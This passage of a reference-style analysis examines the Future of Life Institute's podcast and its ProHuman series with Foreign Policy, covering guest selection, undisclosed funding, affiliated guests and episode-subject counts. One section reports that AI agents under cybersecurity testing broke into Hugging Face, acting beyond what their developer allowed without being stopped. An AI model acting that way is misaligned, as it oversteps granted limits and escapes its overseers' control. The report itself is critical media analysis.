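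Some less famous guests questioned FLI's sense of urgency more directly. On 1 September 2025 Docker interviewed Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, about what interest rates imply for AI. A standard formula gives the real interest rate as *r* = *ρ* + *γg*, where *ρ* measures how impatient people are, *g* is expected growth, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1 per cent and *γ* is 1, expected growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent. If investors came to expect growth of 30 per cent from AI, the rate would rise to 31 per cent, because people who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save. Expecting to die soon would also raise interest rates, because it too gives people little reason to save.

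Rates are nowhere near that high, which suggests that investors expect neither outcome soon, so Aguirre's timeline of one or two years would surprise them. Investors may be mistaken, as they have been about other technologies, and Halperin and Docker discussed how efficient markets are. The argument is still one of the best challenges to FLI's timing that the podcast has aired. Docker released the episode 17 days before Soares argued for a ban.

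Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI challenged the campaign's method. In an interview on 7 May 2026 he defended "radical optionality", by which governments prepare for very advanced AI without committing themselves to rules too early. They would require companies to report their activities, improve testing and cybersecurity, and hire more technical staff, so that they could act quickly if necessary. He and Docker also discussed whether such powers could become too concentrated. In 2020 Moës and Brown had argued on the podcast that advocates should act early because early laws last, but Bullock saw the difficulty of correcting such laws as a reason to wait. Four days later Docker interviewed Aguirre, whose proposals included much firmer rules.

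These guests disagreed with FLI about timing, methods or values. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the podcast had no guest who was working at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind at the time. Of these guests, Goertzel came closest to representing people who want to build superintelligence, but he appeared before FLI asked governments to ban it.

### The summer of 2026 and the autumn episodes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Employees of AI companies wrote in a public letter that the world "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks". On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom Baum and Perry had both interviewed on the podcast, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the industry to coordinate on how fast it moved.

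Max Tegmark, FLI's president, discussed the OpenAI agents on the American news programme Democracy Now! on 30 July. FLI did not release its own podcast episode with him, *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control*, until 13 November. Given this delay, FLI does not seem to have used the podcast mainly for quick publicity and, as with the pause letter, seems to have done its urgent public work elsewhere.

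The five autumn episodes before Tegmark's were mostly about culture, work and psychology. On 29 September Docker spoke with the filmmaker Tom Cozens about *Moloch*, his short film about the AI race. In the Bible, parents sacrifice their children to the god Moloch. Writers on AI use the name for competition that pushes everyone into a result nobody wants, and Aguirre's four races are examples. Docker and Cozens spent much of the episode on theology, sound design and Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*, and about five minutes on the incentives of AI companies. FLI did not say in the notes who paid for the film.

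The following week Docker interviewed Michael Patrick Clarkson about *Delisted*, a film about AI and social erasure. On 13 October the journalist Garrison Lovely appeared in an episode titled "The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us", language Aguirre had used in May. Sherry Turkle of MIT, who has written for decades about people's relationships with computers, then discussed machines that encourage people to become attached to them. Chita-Tegmark's episode followed five days later. FLI's titles for these episodes closely match the Declaration's principles, even where the guests had held their views long before FLI wrote those principles.

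The attack on Hugging Face could support either side of the earlier arguments. Russell had told Perry in 2020 that people would probably see warnings before a catastrophe, and the attack looked like one. Soares thinks a failure that people survive teaches them little about a system that would kill them. Pinker could reply that the attack happened during a test and that OpenAI could then study what went wrong. But the agents had acted outside what OpenAI allowed, and no one stopped them in time.

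Tegmark was a reasonable person to discuss all this, but he was affiliated with the Future of Life Institute and had a settled view, and the institute's title stated his conclusion that the agents show how people could lose control. Someone who had investigated the attack could have explained the evidence firsthand. None of the six guests between late September and mid-November came from an AI company, although the heads of several companies were debating how far to slow down in those months.

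## ProHuman, the 2026 series made with Foreign Policy

In the spring of 2026, FLI was working with *Foreign Policy*, an American magazine on international affairs, on a podcast about treaties. *ProHuman: Governing the Global AI Revolution* shares its name with the declaration FLI had organised that March. According to Foreign Policy's feed, the trailer came out on 28 May. Six full episodes followed weekly in July and August, and Foreign Policy had listed no more by October.

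In each episode, an expert introduces the subject, and then a member of The Elders, the group of former leaders, interviews a specialist. The dates and lengths below come from the show notes to Foreign Policy's *ProHuman* (2026), except those for the first episode. Its details come from the announcement on The Elders' *NEW PODCAST* page, and its date is an estimate from the weekly schedule.

| Date | Episode | Opening expert | Elder and specialist | Minutes |
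|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 July | No Borders | – | Mary Robinson (Ireland) and Yoshua Bengio | – |
| 15 July | Red Lines | Niki Iliadis, The Future Society | Robinson and Stuart Russell | 42 |
| 22 July | Safety First | Chloé Touzet, SaferAI | Juan Manuel Santos (Colombia) and David Song, Korea AI Safety Institute | 30 |
| 29 July | A Better Path | Inbar Bobrovsky, Technology Strategy Roleplay | Helen Clark (New Zealand) and Sam Ramadori, LawZero | 41 |
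| 5 August | AI for ALL | Yolanda Lannquist, Windfall Trust | Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein (Jordan) and Eugenio Garcia, Brazil's tech ambassador | 34 |
| 12 August | ProHuman Institutions | Beatrice Fihn, Lex International | Robinson and Julia Morse, University of California, Santa Barbara | 40 |

### Money and editorial control

Foreign Policy publishes the series under its own name and calls it a co-production with FLI. The Elders, who were starting a programme on AI at the time, say they collaborated with both. None of the three organisations names a funder, producer or editor in its announcements or show notes, or explains who chose the guests and approved the final recordings.

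Foreign Policy has been more specific about other series. In 2025, its *FP Podcasts* page credited the Gates Foundation with part of the funding for one programme and described two others as co-productions with Doha Debates. The term "co-production" suggests that FLI did some of the work on *ProHuman*, but it doesn't make clear who paid. In the notes to Clark's episode, Foreign Policy said who had funded a documentary about a wargame that the episode covered, but not who had funded the podcast.

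Foreign Policy also sells podcast production. On its *FP Studios* page, it offers clients recording, promotion, the use of its reputation and "editorial oversight", under the radio producer Rob Sachs. It presents its podcasts to potential partners as one way to "elevate our partners' thought leadership". These are general offers, and the magazine may have made a different arrangement with FLI. But a partner can still choose the message under this kind of oversight, because an editor can check the facts and cut dull passages in a programme whose conclusion the partner settled beforehand.

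FLI counted the podcast among its campaign materials before the first episode came out. Its July newsletter, *What does global governance of AI look like?*, listed the trailer as one of three resources meant to help establish "how global governance can shape a pro-human future with AI", along with a short film about diplomatic breakthroughs and a new website on global governance.

### Nuclear lessons and global institutions

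Fihn, who had argued for eliminating nuclear weapons on FLI's own show in 2021, opened the last episode by explaining why nuclear technology can be a useful analogy for AI. The strongest part of the analogy is that governments have already tried several ways to control a dangerous technology that many countries want. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects countries to check that they are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. Nearly every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament.

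The analogy is weaker than it first seems. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but anyone who obtains the file containing an AI model can copy it. Advanced chips are a closer match, since few companies can make them and large training runs need thousands. Heim and Docker had discussed monitoring chips for this reason in 2023. Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty Fihn campaigned for, and a similar gap would matter even more for AI. An AI treaty without the United States and China would mostly restrain countries that could not have built superintelligence anyway.

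Robinson then spoke with Morse, a political scientist who founded the Politics of AI Governance Lab at Santa Barbara. According to the Elders, the two discussed the strengths and limits of existing institutions and "why we might need one or more new" ones. FLI goes further on its *Global Governance of AI* website, where it says that sharing AI's benefits and reducing its risks will require one or more institutions to implement and enforce international rules. It counts dozens of proposed designs but almost nothing in existence, apart from a scientific panel and a regular dialogue at the UN. These can inform and convene governments, but they can't inspect a data centre or punish a company.

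Morse was a good choice because she had already researched enforcement without a treaty. She studied the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It cannot fine anyone, but it publishes a list of countries that fall short. Banks become wary of doing business in those countries, so their governments change their laws. Susi Snyder had hoped for a similar effect from the nuclear ban. An AI body could also publish a list, and insurers or investors might act on it. But the method works best on countries that depend on foreign banks, and the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, has much less to fear from a blacklist.

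### The United States and China

In its notes to "A Better Path", Foreign Policy takes the view that treating AI as a race between two superpowers puts humanity at risk, and that cooperation is the way to a good outcome. Bobrovsky's charity tests this idea with Intelligence Rising, a roleplay exercise it has developed since 2019. Players act as governments and companies and decide how to develop AI. Four researchers have written a paper on the lessons from running the exercise 43 times.

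Such games can show participants how a reasonable decision by one side looks threatening to another, but they are weaker evidence about what real governments will do. The designers choose how likely a reckless player is to cause a disaster, and if they set that chance high, players will learn that racing is dangerous. The 43 sessions all used the same assumptions, so running more of them would not test those assumptions.

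Clark and Ramadori discussed how governments could jointly build trustworthy AI that protects their sovereignty. LawZero, which Bengio founded, is trying to develop highly capable AI that is safe by design. FLI was among LawZero's donors when it began in 2025, so Ramadori and Bengio are both affiliated guests. Foreign Policy described LawZero to listeners as a nonprofit startup and did not mention FLI's funding.

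A joint project could appeal to countries like New Zealand and Canada, which would otherwise have to buy AI from American or Chinese companies. They could start without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree, but without such an agreement the project would not stop the race. If it built a system as powerful as its rivals', it might even add a competitor, and its supporters would have to show that its system was safer. Cooperation between smaller countries therefore needs a separate argument from cooperation between the two superpowers.

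None of the three speakers came from an American or Chinese institution, so listeners did not hear from anyone whose job involved weighing a rival's intentions. The closest Foreign Policy came to presenting the companies' side was a link in the notes to a Davos discussion between Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

### Sharing AI's benefits

In the next episode, Lannquist, who leads work on global AI governance at Windfall Trust, explained why developing countries in Africa may miss out on the benefits of AI. Windfall Trust began inside FLI before becoming a separate nonprofit, which makes Lannquist an affiliated guest. Foreign Policy called the trust a policy-focused nonprofit and linked to the trust's policy paper on sharing benefits, but didn't mention that it came from FLI. FLI was listed as co-producer a few lines away, but listeners had no way to know the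 two were connected.

The magazine says in the notes that no mechanisms exist for sharing AI's profits with the rest of the population. That is too strong, because companies pay taxes and pension funds own their shares. But these mechanisms mostly work inside rich countries. An African government can't easily tax the profits of a Californian company whose chatbot its citizens use, even if some of them helped train it by labelling data.

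The trust's name recalls an older proposal, in which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Suppose a company promises a fifth of its annual profits above $500 billion and later earns $700 billion in a year. It would owe $40 billion, or about $5 per person worldwide. If the money went only to the poorest 700 million people, each would get about $57. A company might make this promise because it will probably never earn that much, so the promise costs it little today. Persuading the company to pay would be harder, especially if its competitors had promised nothing.

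Zeid, a former UN human rights chief, then talked with Garcia about how to spread the benefits fairly across the world. Garcia represents Brazil, which would have to negotiate any such arrangement and has an obvious interest in a generous one. Benefit-sharing is also a bargaining tool. FLI says on its governance website that many countries without leading AI companies are likely to join an international agreement only if they get a share of the gains, much as countries accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

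The safety risk depends on what governments share. Money, cheaper medicines or free access to a specialised program would add little danger. If a country received the most powerful models to run as it liked, more people could misuse them, and an agreement meant to control AI would end up spreading it. Tool AI of the kind Aguirre proposes could ease this conflict between sharing and safety.

### The AI treaty builder

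Foreign Policy linked to FLI's AI Treaty Builder in its notes to all of these episodes. FLI describes it as an interactive tool that lets users assemble the components of an international agreement on AI. FLI's governance website divides such an agreement into seven "building blocks": red lines, safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit-sharing, compliance mechanisms and institutional arrangements.

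A treaty prohibiting AI systems from copying themselves without permission, for example, would start with that red line, but it would also need a way to detect violations. FLI favours checks built into the computing hardware, which could let inspectors confirm what a data centre was doing without seeing a company's secrets. An institution would have to carry out the inspections, and benefit-sharing could persuade other countries to sign. FLI found no existing initiative that covers either compliance or emergency response.

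The tool lets users consider what kind of treaty to have, but it leaves out the more basic disagreement over whether a treaty is the best approach. Someone who thinks national laws or company liability would work better has little reason to assemble one.

The building blocks also look very much like the plan for *ProHuman*. The series opens with an episode on why AI's risks cross borders, the case the Future of Life Institute (FLI) makes at the top of its website. It then covers red lines, safety standards, cooperation, benefit-sharing and institutions, in the same order as the site. It has no separate episodes on emergency response or compliance, though The Elders say Robinson and Russell discussed how to verify and enforce prohibitions. The shared order suggests that FLI helped to write the outline, but any editor might choose some of these subjects for a series on governing AI.

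### What the magazine added

At least three of the eleven guests the partners name are affiliated with FLI. Russell had also worked with FLI on *Slaughterbots*, and Iliadis works for The Future Society, as Moës did when Perry interviewed him in 2020. Song, Garcia and Morse came from a research institute, a government and a university, which have their own interests. This share of affiliated guests is not unusual for FLI, but *Foreign Policy* could have used its contacts to lower it.

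The Elders were also unlikely to be hostile interviewers. They had published an open letter with FLI in 2024, and later in 2026 the two organisations helped sponsor a forum in New York that called for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. Robinson had been Docker's guest in the Future of Life Institute's *Mary Robinson (Former President of Ireland) on Long-View Leadership* (2024), where they spent about three minutes on AI and another three on barriers to international cooperation. Former presidents and prime ministers know which promises governments keep, and they could press a specialist on that better than Docker could, but they had only part of a 30- or 40-minute episode to do it.

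Foreign Policy introduced none of the guests as an opponent of international AI rules. The partnership with a news organisation therefore produced a narrower range of opinion than FLI's own podcast had offered over the previous year, when Docker interviewed Halperin on what interest rates imply and Bullock on keeping options open. A diplomat whose government rejects binding rules could have explained what a treaty would have to offer for that government to sign, which the series needed even for its own purposes.

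Foreign Policy credited FLI as co-producer and explained that the hosts were members of The Elders. It did not say that FLI was campaigning for the kind of agreement the guests were discussing, although FLI lists "Promoting a Global AI Agreement" among its main projects. FLI's own podcast carries the institute's name, and for years FLI told listeners that the interviews did not necessarily represent its views. By contrast, a listener who finds *ProHuman* sees a news magazine named as the author, and may reasonably assume that its journalists decided which questions to treat as open.

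Foreign Policy's most visible contribution was its audience. It tells potential clients that it has more than a million Twitter followers and that world leaders rely on its "impartial" coverage, a reputation FLI cannot claim while lobbying for a treaty. The magazine may also have improved the scripts or turned down guests whom FLI suggested, but unless it says it did, the evidence favours the view that it lent its name to a campaign. The campaigning was milder than in the Miotti episode. The ProHuman notes invited listeners to learn more about FLI and try designing a treaty, but did not ask them to contact a lawmaker or donate.

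## What a count of the episodes shows

The usual account is that FLI's podcast moved from philosophy to policy. Perry's conversations about meditation fit that account but Conn's early interviews about treaties do not, so anyone can argue for or against it by choosing examples. Counting every release over several months is a fairer test, as long as the rules for sorting episodes are clear.

### Rules for sorting

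The classification is this reference's own. It relies on titles, episode notes and chapter times, and another person would sort some episodes differently. Each release gets one main subject. The title usually settles it, and where a title fits two subjects, the one with more chapter time wins. The five subjects are:

- **Philosophy:** mind, value, wisdom, the nature of reality and the very distant future.
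- **Technical alignment:** methods for making AI safe, along with forecasts of AI progress and arguments over whether it will be dangerous.
- **AI policy:** AI governance, including autonomous weapons and the conduct of AI companies.
- **Other risks:** nuclear weapons, climate change, disease and existential risk in general.
- **Social effects of AI:** work, medicine, families, culture and how people think.

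A separate column counts the episodes in which FLI's team reviewed its own work. The count leaves out *ProHuman*, which Foreign Policy publishes, and *Imagine A World*, whose eight stories would dominate the count for late 2023.

The September 2020 interview with Iason Gabriel is hard to classify because its title mentions philosophical questions, but those questions were about AI alignment. It is counted here under philosophy, based on its title. Moving it to technical alignment would cut that year's philosophy total from eight to seven and raise the technical alignment total from four to five.

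Michael Toscano's interview of May 2026 is harder to classify. The title calls chatbots a rival to the family, which is a social effect, but the Future of Life Institute summarises the conversation as being about "family-centered AI policy". The chapter times reprinted by Play Podcasts show almost 25 minutes on families and the design of companion apps, then about 17 on governance and political movements, so the episode counts as a social effect. Counting it as policy would raise the policy total from three episodes to four in a group of 15.

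### Subjects from 2016 to 2026

The table covers all 23 conversations of 2020 and eight releases from 2016. For the other years, it covers one continuous run of the main show's releases from each. Two extra runs, from 2021 and the winter of 2022–23, cover the gap, during which Perry left and OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Period | Releases | Philosophy | Technical alignment | AI policy | Other risks | Social effects of AI | FLI's own work |
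|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Late April–24 September 2019 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 2020 | 23 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 January–1 June 2021 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 October 2022–12 January 2023 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Late May–December 2023 | 14 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| September–December 2025 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
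| 7 January–12 June 2026 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The podcast's coverage of philosophy peaked under Perry, rather than at the start, and later declined. Of the 12 conversations from October 2020 to April 2021 listed on FLI's page headed *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century*, five were mainly about philosophy or wisdom. Philosophy was still the main subject of four of Docker's first 15 episodes. Since late May 2023, it has been the main subject of only one of the 41 releases in the table, MacAskill's interview.

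AI policy rose from 17 per cent of releases in 2020 to 42 per cent in late 2025, then fell to 20 per cent in early 2026, when social effects became the largest group. The shift towards social effects continued in the six episodes released between 29 September and 13 November 2026. Five were mainly about culture, work or psychology, and Max Tegmark's was about losing control of AI.

The bigger change was that the podcast stopped covering risks other than AI. In the summer of 2019, 12 of 17 releases dealt with other risks. Nine of those 12 belonged to the climate series *Not Cool*, but even without it the share was three in eight. None of the 27 releases since September 2025 has dealt with a risk other than AI. The feed description on Play Podcasts still lists the older risks, so a new subscriber might expect to hear about them.

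The result also depends on what counts as policy. The table puts nuclear treaties under other risks. If policy included any discussion of what governments should do about a dangerous technology, half of the 2016 releases would qualify, with Wright's and Perry's nuclear interviews and the episode on the UN's ban vote added to the one on autonomous weapons. The early 2026 count would rise to six of 15 episodes, with the addition of Deric Cheng on taxes and welfare after AGI, Toscano on families and Claire Boine on legal gaps. On that definition, policy's share of episodes fell during Perry's philosophical years and then recovered.

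Assigning one main subject to each release also hides a good deal, including philosophy that still comes up as a digression. Steven Adler's interview about competition between AI companies contains a 13-minute chapter on animals and superintelligence. In April 2025 Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute talked with Docker about international AI governance, but they also spent five minutes on whether people invent or discover technology, according to Play Podcasts.

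### Comparison with FLI's own labels

The Future of Life Institute's own topic labels offer a partial check on this count. By mid-2025 the institute had tagged 103 podcast items as AI, 37 as climate and environment, 20 as nuclear and nine as biotech, and its four series labels added up to 225 releases. If no item has both the climate and nuclear tags, the two topics make up about a quarter of the archive, which agrees with what the table shows for the early years.

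The labels are much less helpful for policy. FLI had tagged only seven items as AI policy, while the table has 15 by the end of 2023, even though it covers only part of the archive. The most likely reason is that whoever tagged the episodes marked most of them just as AI. The list has no label for philosophy, so FLI's categories cannot show whether philosophy declined. The tags on the podcast's separate site are even broader. In April 2026 FLI filed Carina Prunkl's interview about testing AI under "Existential Risk" and Peter Wildeford's forecasts under "Technology & Future".

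FLI's dated list of episodes, *Our content*, also has gaps. It shows nothing between 1 and 18 September 2025, but Play Podcasts lists an interview with Luke Drago on 10 September. The table therefore follows the podcast directories where they disagree with FLI's list.

### Affiliated guests

FLI's staff and founders appeared in about the same share of conversations in early 2026 as in 2020. In 2020 they appeared in three of 23 (13 per cent): Anthony Aguirre on the nature of reality, Jared Brown on AI policy with Nicolas Moës, and Aguirre again with Emilia Javorsky on lessons from COVID-19. From January to mid-June 2026 they appeared in three of 15 releases (20 per cent), Javorsky in two and Aguirre in one. One of Javorsky's releases was her essay read aloud rather than an interview, and without it the 2026 figure is two in 14 (14 per cent).

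This reference also counts guests as affiliated if they work for organisations that FLI created. Oly Sourbut, a guest in January 2026, works for the Future of Life Foundation, which FLI set up, and Cheng works for Windfall Trust, which began inside FLI. They bring the 2026 total to five in 15. The 2020 total stays at three in 23, because no guest that year came from such an organisation. Part of this difference comes from FLI's growth, since starting new organisations gives it more affiliates to invite, even if its host chooses guests as before.

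This reference's full definition of an affiliate also includes people who advise FLI or receive its money, which changes the 2020 count more than the 2026 count. George Church, who discussed synthetic biology, and Stuart Russell were both among FLI's scientific advisers. The smallpox episode of December 2020, listed by Play Podcasts, featured William Foege and the son of Viktor Zhdanov, to whom FLI had just given its Future of Life Award. It is debatable whether a prize for work done decades earlier makes someone an affiliate. The prize could hardly have influenced the work, but it did give the guests a reason to speak warmly of FLI.

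| Who counts as affiliated | 2020 | January–12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FLI staff and founders | 3 of 23 | 3 of 15 |
| The same, without the essay reading | 3 of 23 | 2 of 14 |
| Staff, founders and people from bodies FLI created | 3 of 23 | 5 of 15 |
| All of these, plus scientific advisers and prize winners | 6 of 23 | 5 of 15 or more |

The shares in the last row, 26 per cent for 2020 and 33 per cent for 2026, are minimums because they don't count a guest as affiliated on the basis of a grant to an employer. FLI's 2015 grants went partly to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and to MIRI, which employed several of Perry's guests. FLI has since become a much larger funder of charities, so some of Docker's guests may well work for recipients. Counting these guests would raise both figures, but it would probably exaggerate the influence of money they never handled.

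Chance could easily produce differences of this size. In the most striking comparison, three in 23 against five in 15, scattering the eight affiliated episodes at random over all 38 releases would put five or more in early 2026 about 14 per cent of the time. For staff and founders alone, three in 23 against three in 15, chance would put at least three in 2026 about 44 per cent of the time. Even these calculations understate the role of chance, because they treat every release as a separate decision, and Javorsky's two came out within a week and concerned the same essay.

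The share of episodes with staff or founders as guests depends as much on the year chosen as on the counting rule, and it shows no clear trend. They were guests in three of the nine releases from the first five months of 2021. They were guests in none of Docker's first 15 episodes, though Javorsky conducted two of the interviews. They appeared in two of the 14 episodes from late 2023 and none of the 12 from September to December 2025. Including the autumn episodes with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Tegmark, they were guests in five of the 21 releases from 2026 in this count, a lower share than in early 2021.

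People in FLI's circle have a larger share of the podcast by listening time than by episode count. The 15 releases of early 2026 run to about 20 and a half hours, and Javorsky and Aguirre account for five and a half of those hours, or 27 per cent. Adding Sourbut and Cheng raises the figure to 38 per cent.

### Opponents

Opponents were rare in every period. An opponent here is a guest who had publicly rejected the main position FLI then held on the subject of the interview. Only three of the table's 113 releases clearly featured one: Robin Hanson's interviews of 2016 and November 2022, and Steven Pinker's 2020 debate with Russell. Hanson's other 2022 episode was about aliens, on which FLI has no position.

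Three more are borderline. Paul Scharre criticised FLI's campaign on autonomous weapons but gave both sides of the argument about a ban, Jason Crawford preferred milder remedies than a pause, and Charlie Bullock wanted to hold off on firm rules. Including them brings the total to six, about one in 20. Ben Goertzel's May 2025 interview would have added another, but it falls outside the periods in the table.

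The count is probably too low, because notes rarely mention what a guest has said elsewhere, and a guest may disagree with FLI without having written about it. But it doesn't support the idea that the podcast once had many critics and later dropped them. FLI's views on AI now give critics more to oppose. In 2020 a critic had to reject a general worry about the future or a ban on one kind of weapon. Since October 2025, anyone who wants governments to test and license the most powerful systems, but not prohibit them, also disagrees with the institute. Many people in AI policy hold that view, so FLI should now find it easier to recruit opponents as guests.

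### Calls to action

Requests to listeners became less common as FLI's campaigning grew. The notes reprinted by Play Podcasts included requests for donations for at least eight of the nine releases from early 2021, and two of those also advertised policy jobs at FLI. None of the 15 sets of notes from October 2022 to January 2023 included a comparable request, and only four of the 20 releases from November 2025 to June 2026 did. This count excludes feedback surveys because they don't commit listeners to anything.

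The four requests were quite different. Sourbut's interview ended with a short chapter on how to get involved, and Ryan Kidd advised applicants to his training programme for AI safety researchers. Aguirre's notes, reprinted by Play Podcasts, linked to suggested actions, and only Andrea Miotti's offered a tool for contacting lawmakers.

The climate interviews of 2019 make it harder to claim that calls to action have grown more political. Play Podcasts lists what individuals can or should do among the topics in its notes to three of the first eight episodes of *Not Cool*, and Conn's Earth Day interview covered "what we can all do to make a difference". These discussions offered advice more than they made requests, so the tally would mix the two if it included them, but they show that Conn, too, expected her audience to act.

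### Explanations for the change

Each of the three hosts had strong interests, which explain the early changes well. Conn was alarmed about the climate in 2019, and her climate series made up about half of that year's releases. Perry cared about consciousness and wisdom, and under him 11 of the 32 releases in the table were about philosophy. Both changes could have happened without a plan by FLI, which put a disclaimer on one of Perry's conversations.

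The same explanation fails for the years since 2022. Docker studied philosophy, so his background would predict more philosophy episodes. He has hosted nearly everything since October 2022, yet in that period philosophy and other risks each fell from four in 15 releases to none in 15, while social effects rose from none to seven. The host alone cannot explain this change unless his interests also changed. They may have, since many people with broad interests became preoccupied with AI in those years.

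FLI's money is a weak explanation for the podcast's turn to AI policy. Buterin's gift arrived in 2021, but in January 2022 Perry was still interviewing David Chalmers about whether virtual worlds are real, according to Play Podcasts. The podcast did not grow with the budget either. FLI released fewer than half as many episodes in 2024 as in 2019, when it was still a small organisation. Buterin's donation probably reduced the need for donation appeals, and it paid for the campaigns that later covered the same subjects as the podcast.

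Strategy is a more plausible explanation, since FLI's priorities changed in the same direction as the show's. By November 2026 the menu above FLI's *What Happens When Insiders Sound the Alarm on AI?* (2025) listed four recent projects: the Pro-Human Assembly, an index of AI companies' safety, the Pro-Human AI Declaration and Protect What's Human. Biotechnology and nuclear weapons were still stated focus areas, but none of the recent projects was about either. An employee choosing guests for such an organisation would probably favour AI as a topic without being told to.

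If the podcast had been a main tool of FLI's campaigns, though, its episodes should have followed FLI's demands more closely. Policy episodes were most common, at five in 12, in the months around the Statement on Superintelligence, but only one episode in that group argued mainly for the Statement's premise, and none was about the Statement itself. Episodes on social effects became more common in early 2026, alongside the Pro-Human campaign, but Sourbut and Cheng both appeared in January, before the Declaration. FLI also had other ways to reach the public, such as its Digital Media Accelerator, which, according to FLI's podcast archive, pays outside creators for content that raises awareness of AI.

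The shift in the whole AI debate after ChatGPT best explains the timing. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and Docker's 15 December conversation with Anders Sandberg was about it, including whether language models can write college essays. By the second half of 2023, only one release in 14 was about anything other than AI. Before ChatGPT, an interview about how machines affect families would have been mostly speculation, but by 2026 Docker could ask about products that children were using. FLI was not the only publisher to narrow its interests. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism and a long interview show of its own, announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on AGI.

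This explanation also has a weakness, because FLI helped shape the debate it was supposedly following. The pause letter was one of the main events of 2023, and public interest in AI is hard to treat as an outside influence when the podcast's publisher was working to increase it. Docker's arrival, ChatGPT and the letter also came within six months of one another, so a count by year cannot cleanly separate their effects. Comparing the podcast with several interview shows that covered the same subjects but had no campaign behind them would help. If those shows also lost their nuclear and climate episodes, there would be little need to explain the change in FLI's podcast by causes inside the institute.

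### Advocacy groups as publishers

Media scholars have studied the same problem at larger organisations, mostly humanitarian and human rights groups. In *NGOs as Newsmakers* (2018), Matthew Powers examined how groups such as Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Oxfam came to employ reporters and photographers as newspapers cut their foreign coverage. He found that these groups cover places and subjects that news organisations ignore. But they still depend on traditional media and political elites, and the expectations of donors, officials and journalists influence what they produce.

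Powers's findings fit FLI in part. Its podcast gave Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah hours to explain technical work that few newspapers would have covered in 2020, which is the benefit he describes. His account of media pressure also suggests that an advocacy group's programme would follow the news, as Docker's did after ChatGPT. But FLI is less dependent than his organisations in that it can publish an interview of any length without persuading an editor to take it.

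Caroline Fisher (2016) argues in *The advocacy continuum* that all journalism contains some advocacy, from subtle to overt, and that the degree depends on the organisation, the journalist, the sources and how the work is made. Looking for a line between journalism and advocacy may therefore be a mistake. On this view, the same podcast can contain both Basil Halperin on interest rates and Miotti on a global ban, and judging it as a whole will mislead people about each. Fisher's approach favours looking at episodes one by one, and a table of subjects can't replace that.

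Independence is a stricter standard. In *The Elements of Journalism*, Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel (2001) accept that journalists may have opinions but hold that they must stay independent of the people they cover. Docker often asks good questions, but he can't meet that standard when he interviews Aguirre, the chief executive of his employer. An outside interviewer would solve the problem for such episodes, as when Nathan Labenz questioned Jaan Tallinn in 2023, although Labenz was sympathetic and FLI chose to release the interview.

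Money can also affect coverage without anyone giving orders. Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright (2019), in *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism*, interviewed people who make and fund nonprofit international news. They found that foundations did not try to influence stories directly, but that their support gave journalists reasons to prefer certain themes and work likely to have an "impact". A host who works for FLI could respond to similar incentives and stop making episodes on nuclear winter, for example, without being told to. Such incentives could help explain the missing subjects more than the missing opponents, who were rare before FLI had much money.

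Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but research on advertising suggests that its placement matters. In *Going Native*, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans (2016) showed people an advertisement disguised as an online article. Fewer than one in ten recognised it as an advertisement, and a label in the middle or at the end of the text worked better than one at the top, where readers tended to miss it. The result applies only loosely to a podcast with its publisher's name in the title, which is far less deceptive, but it suggests that FLI should not rely on the show's name or on notes that many listeners never open. When the conversation reaches a ban that FLI is campaigning for or a recipient of its grants, Docker could mention the connection aloud.
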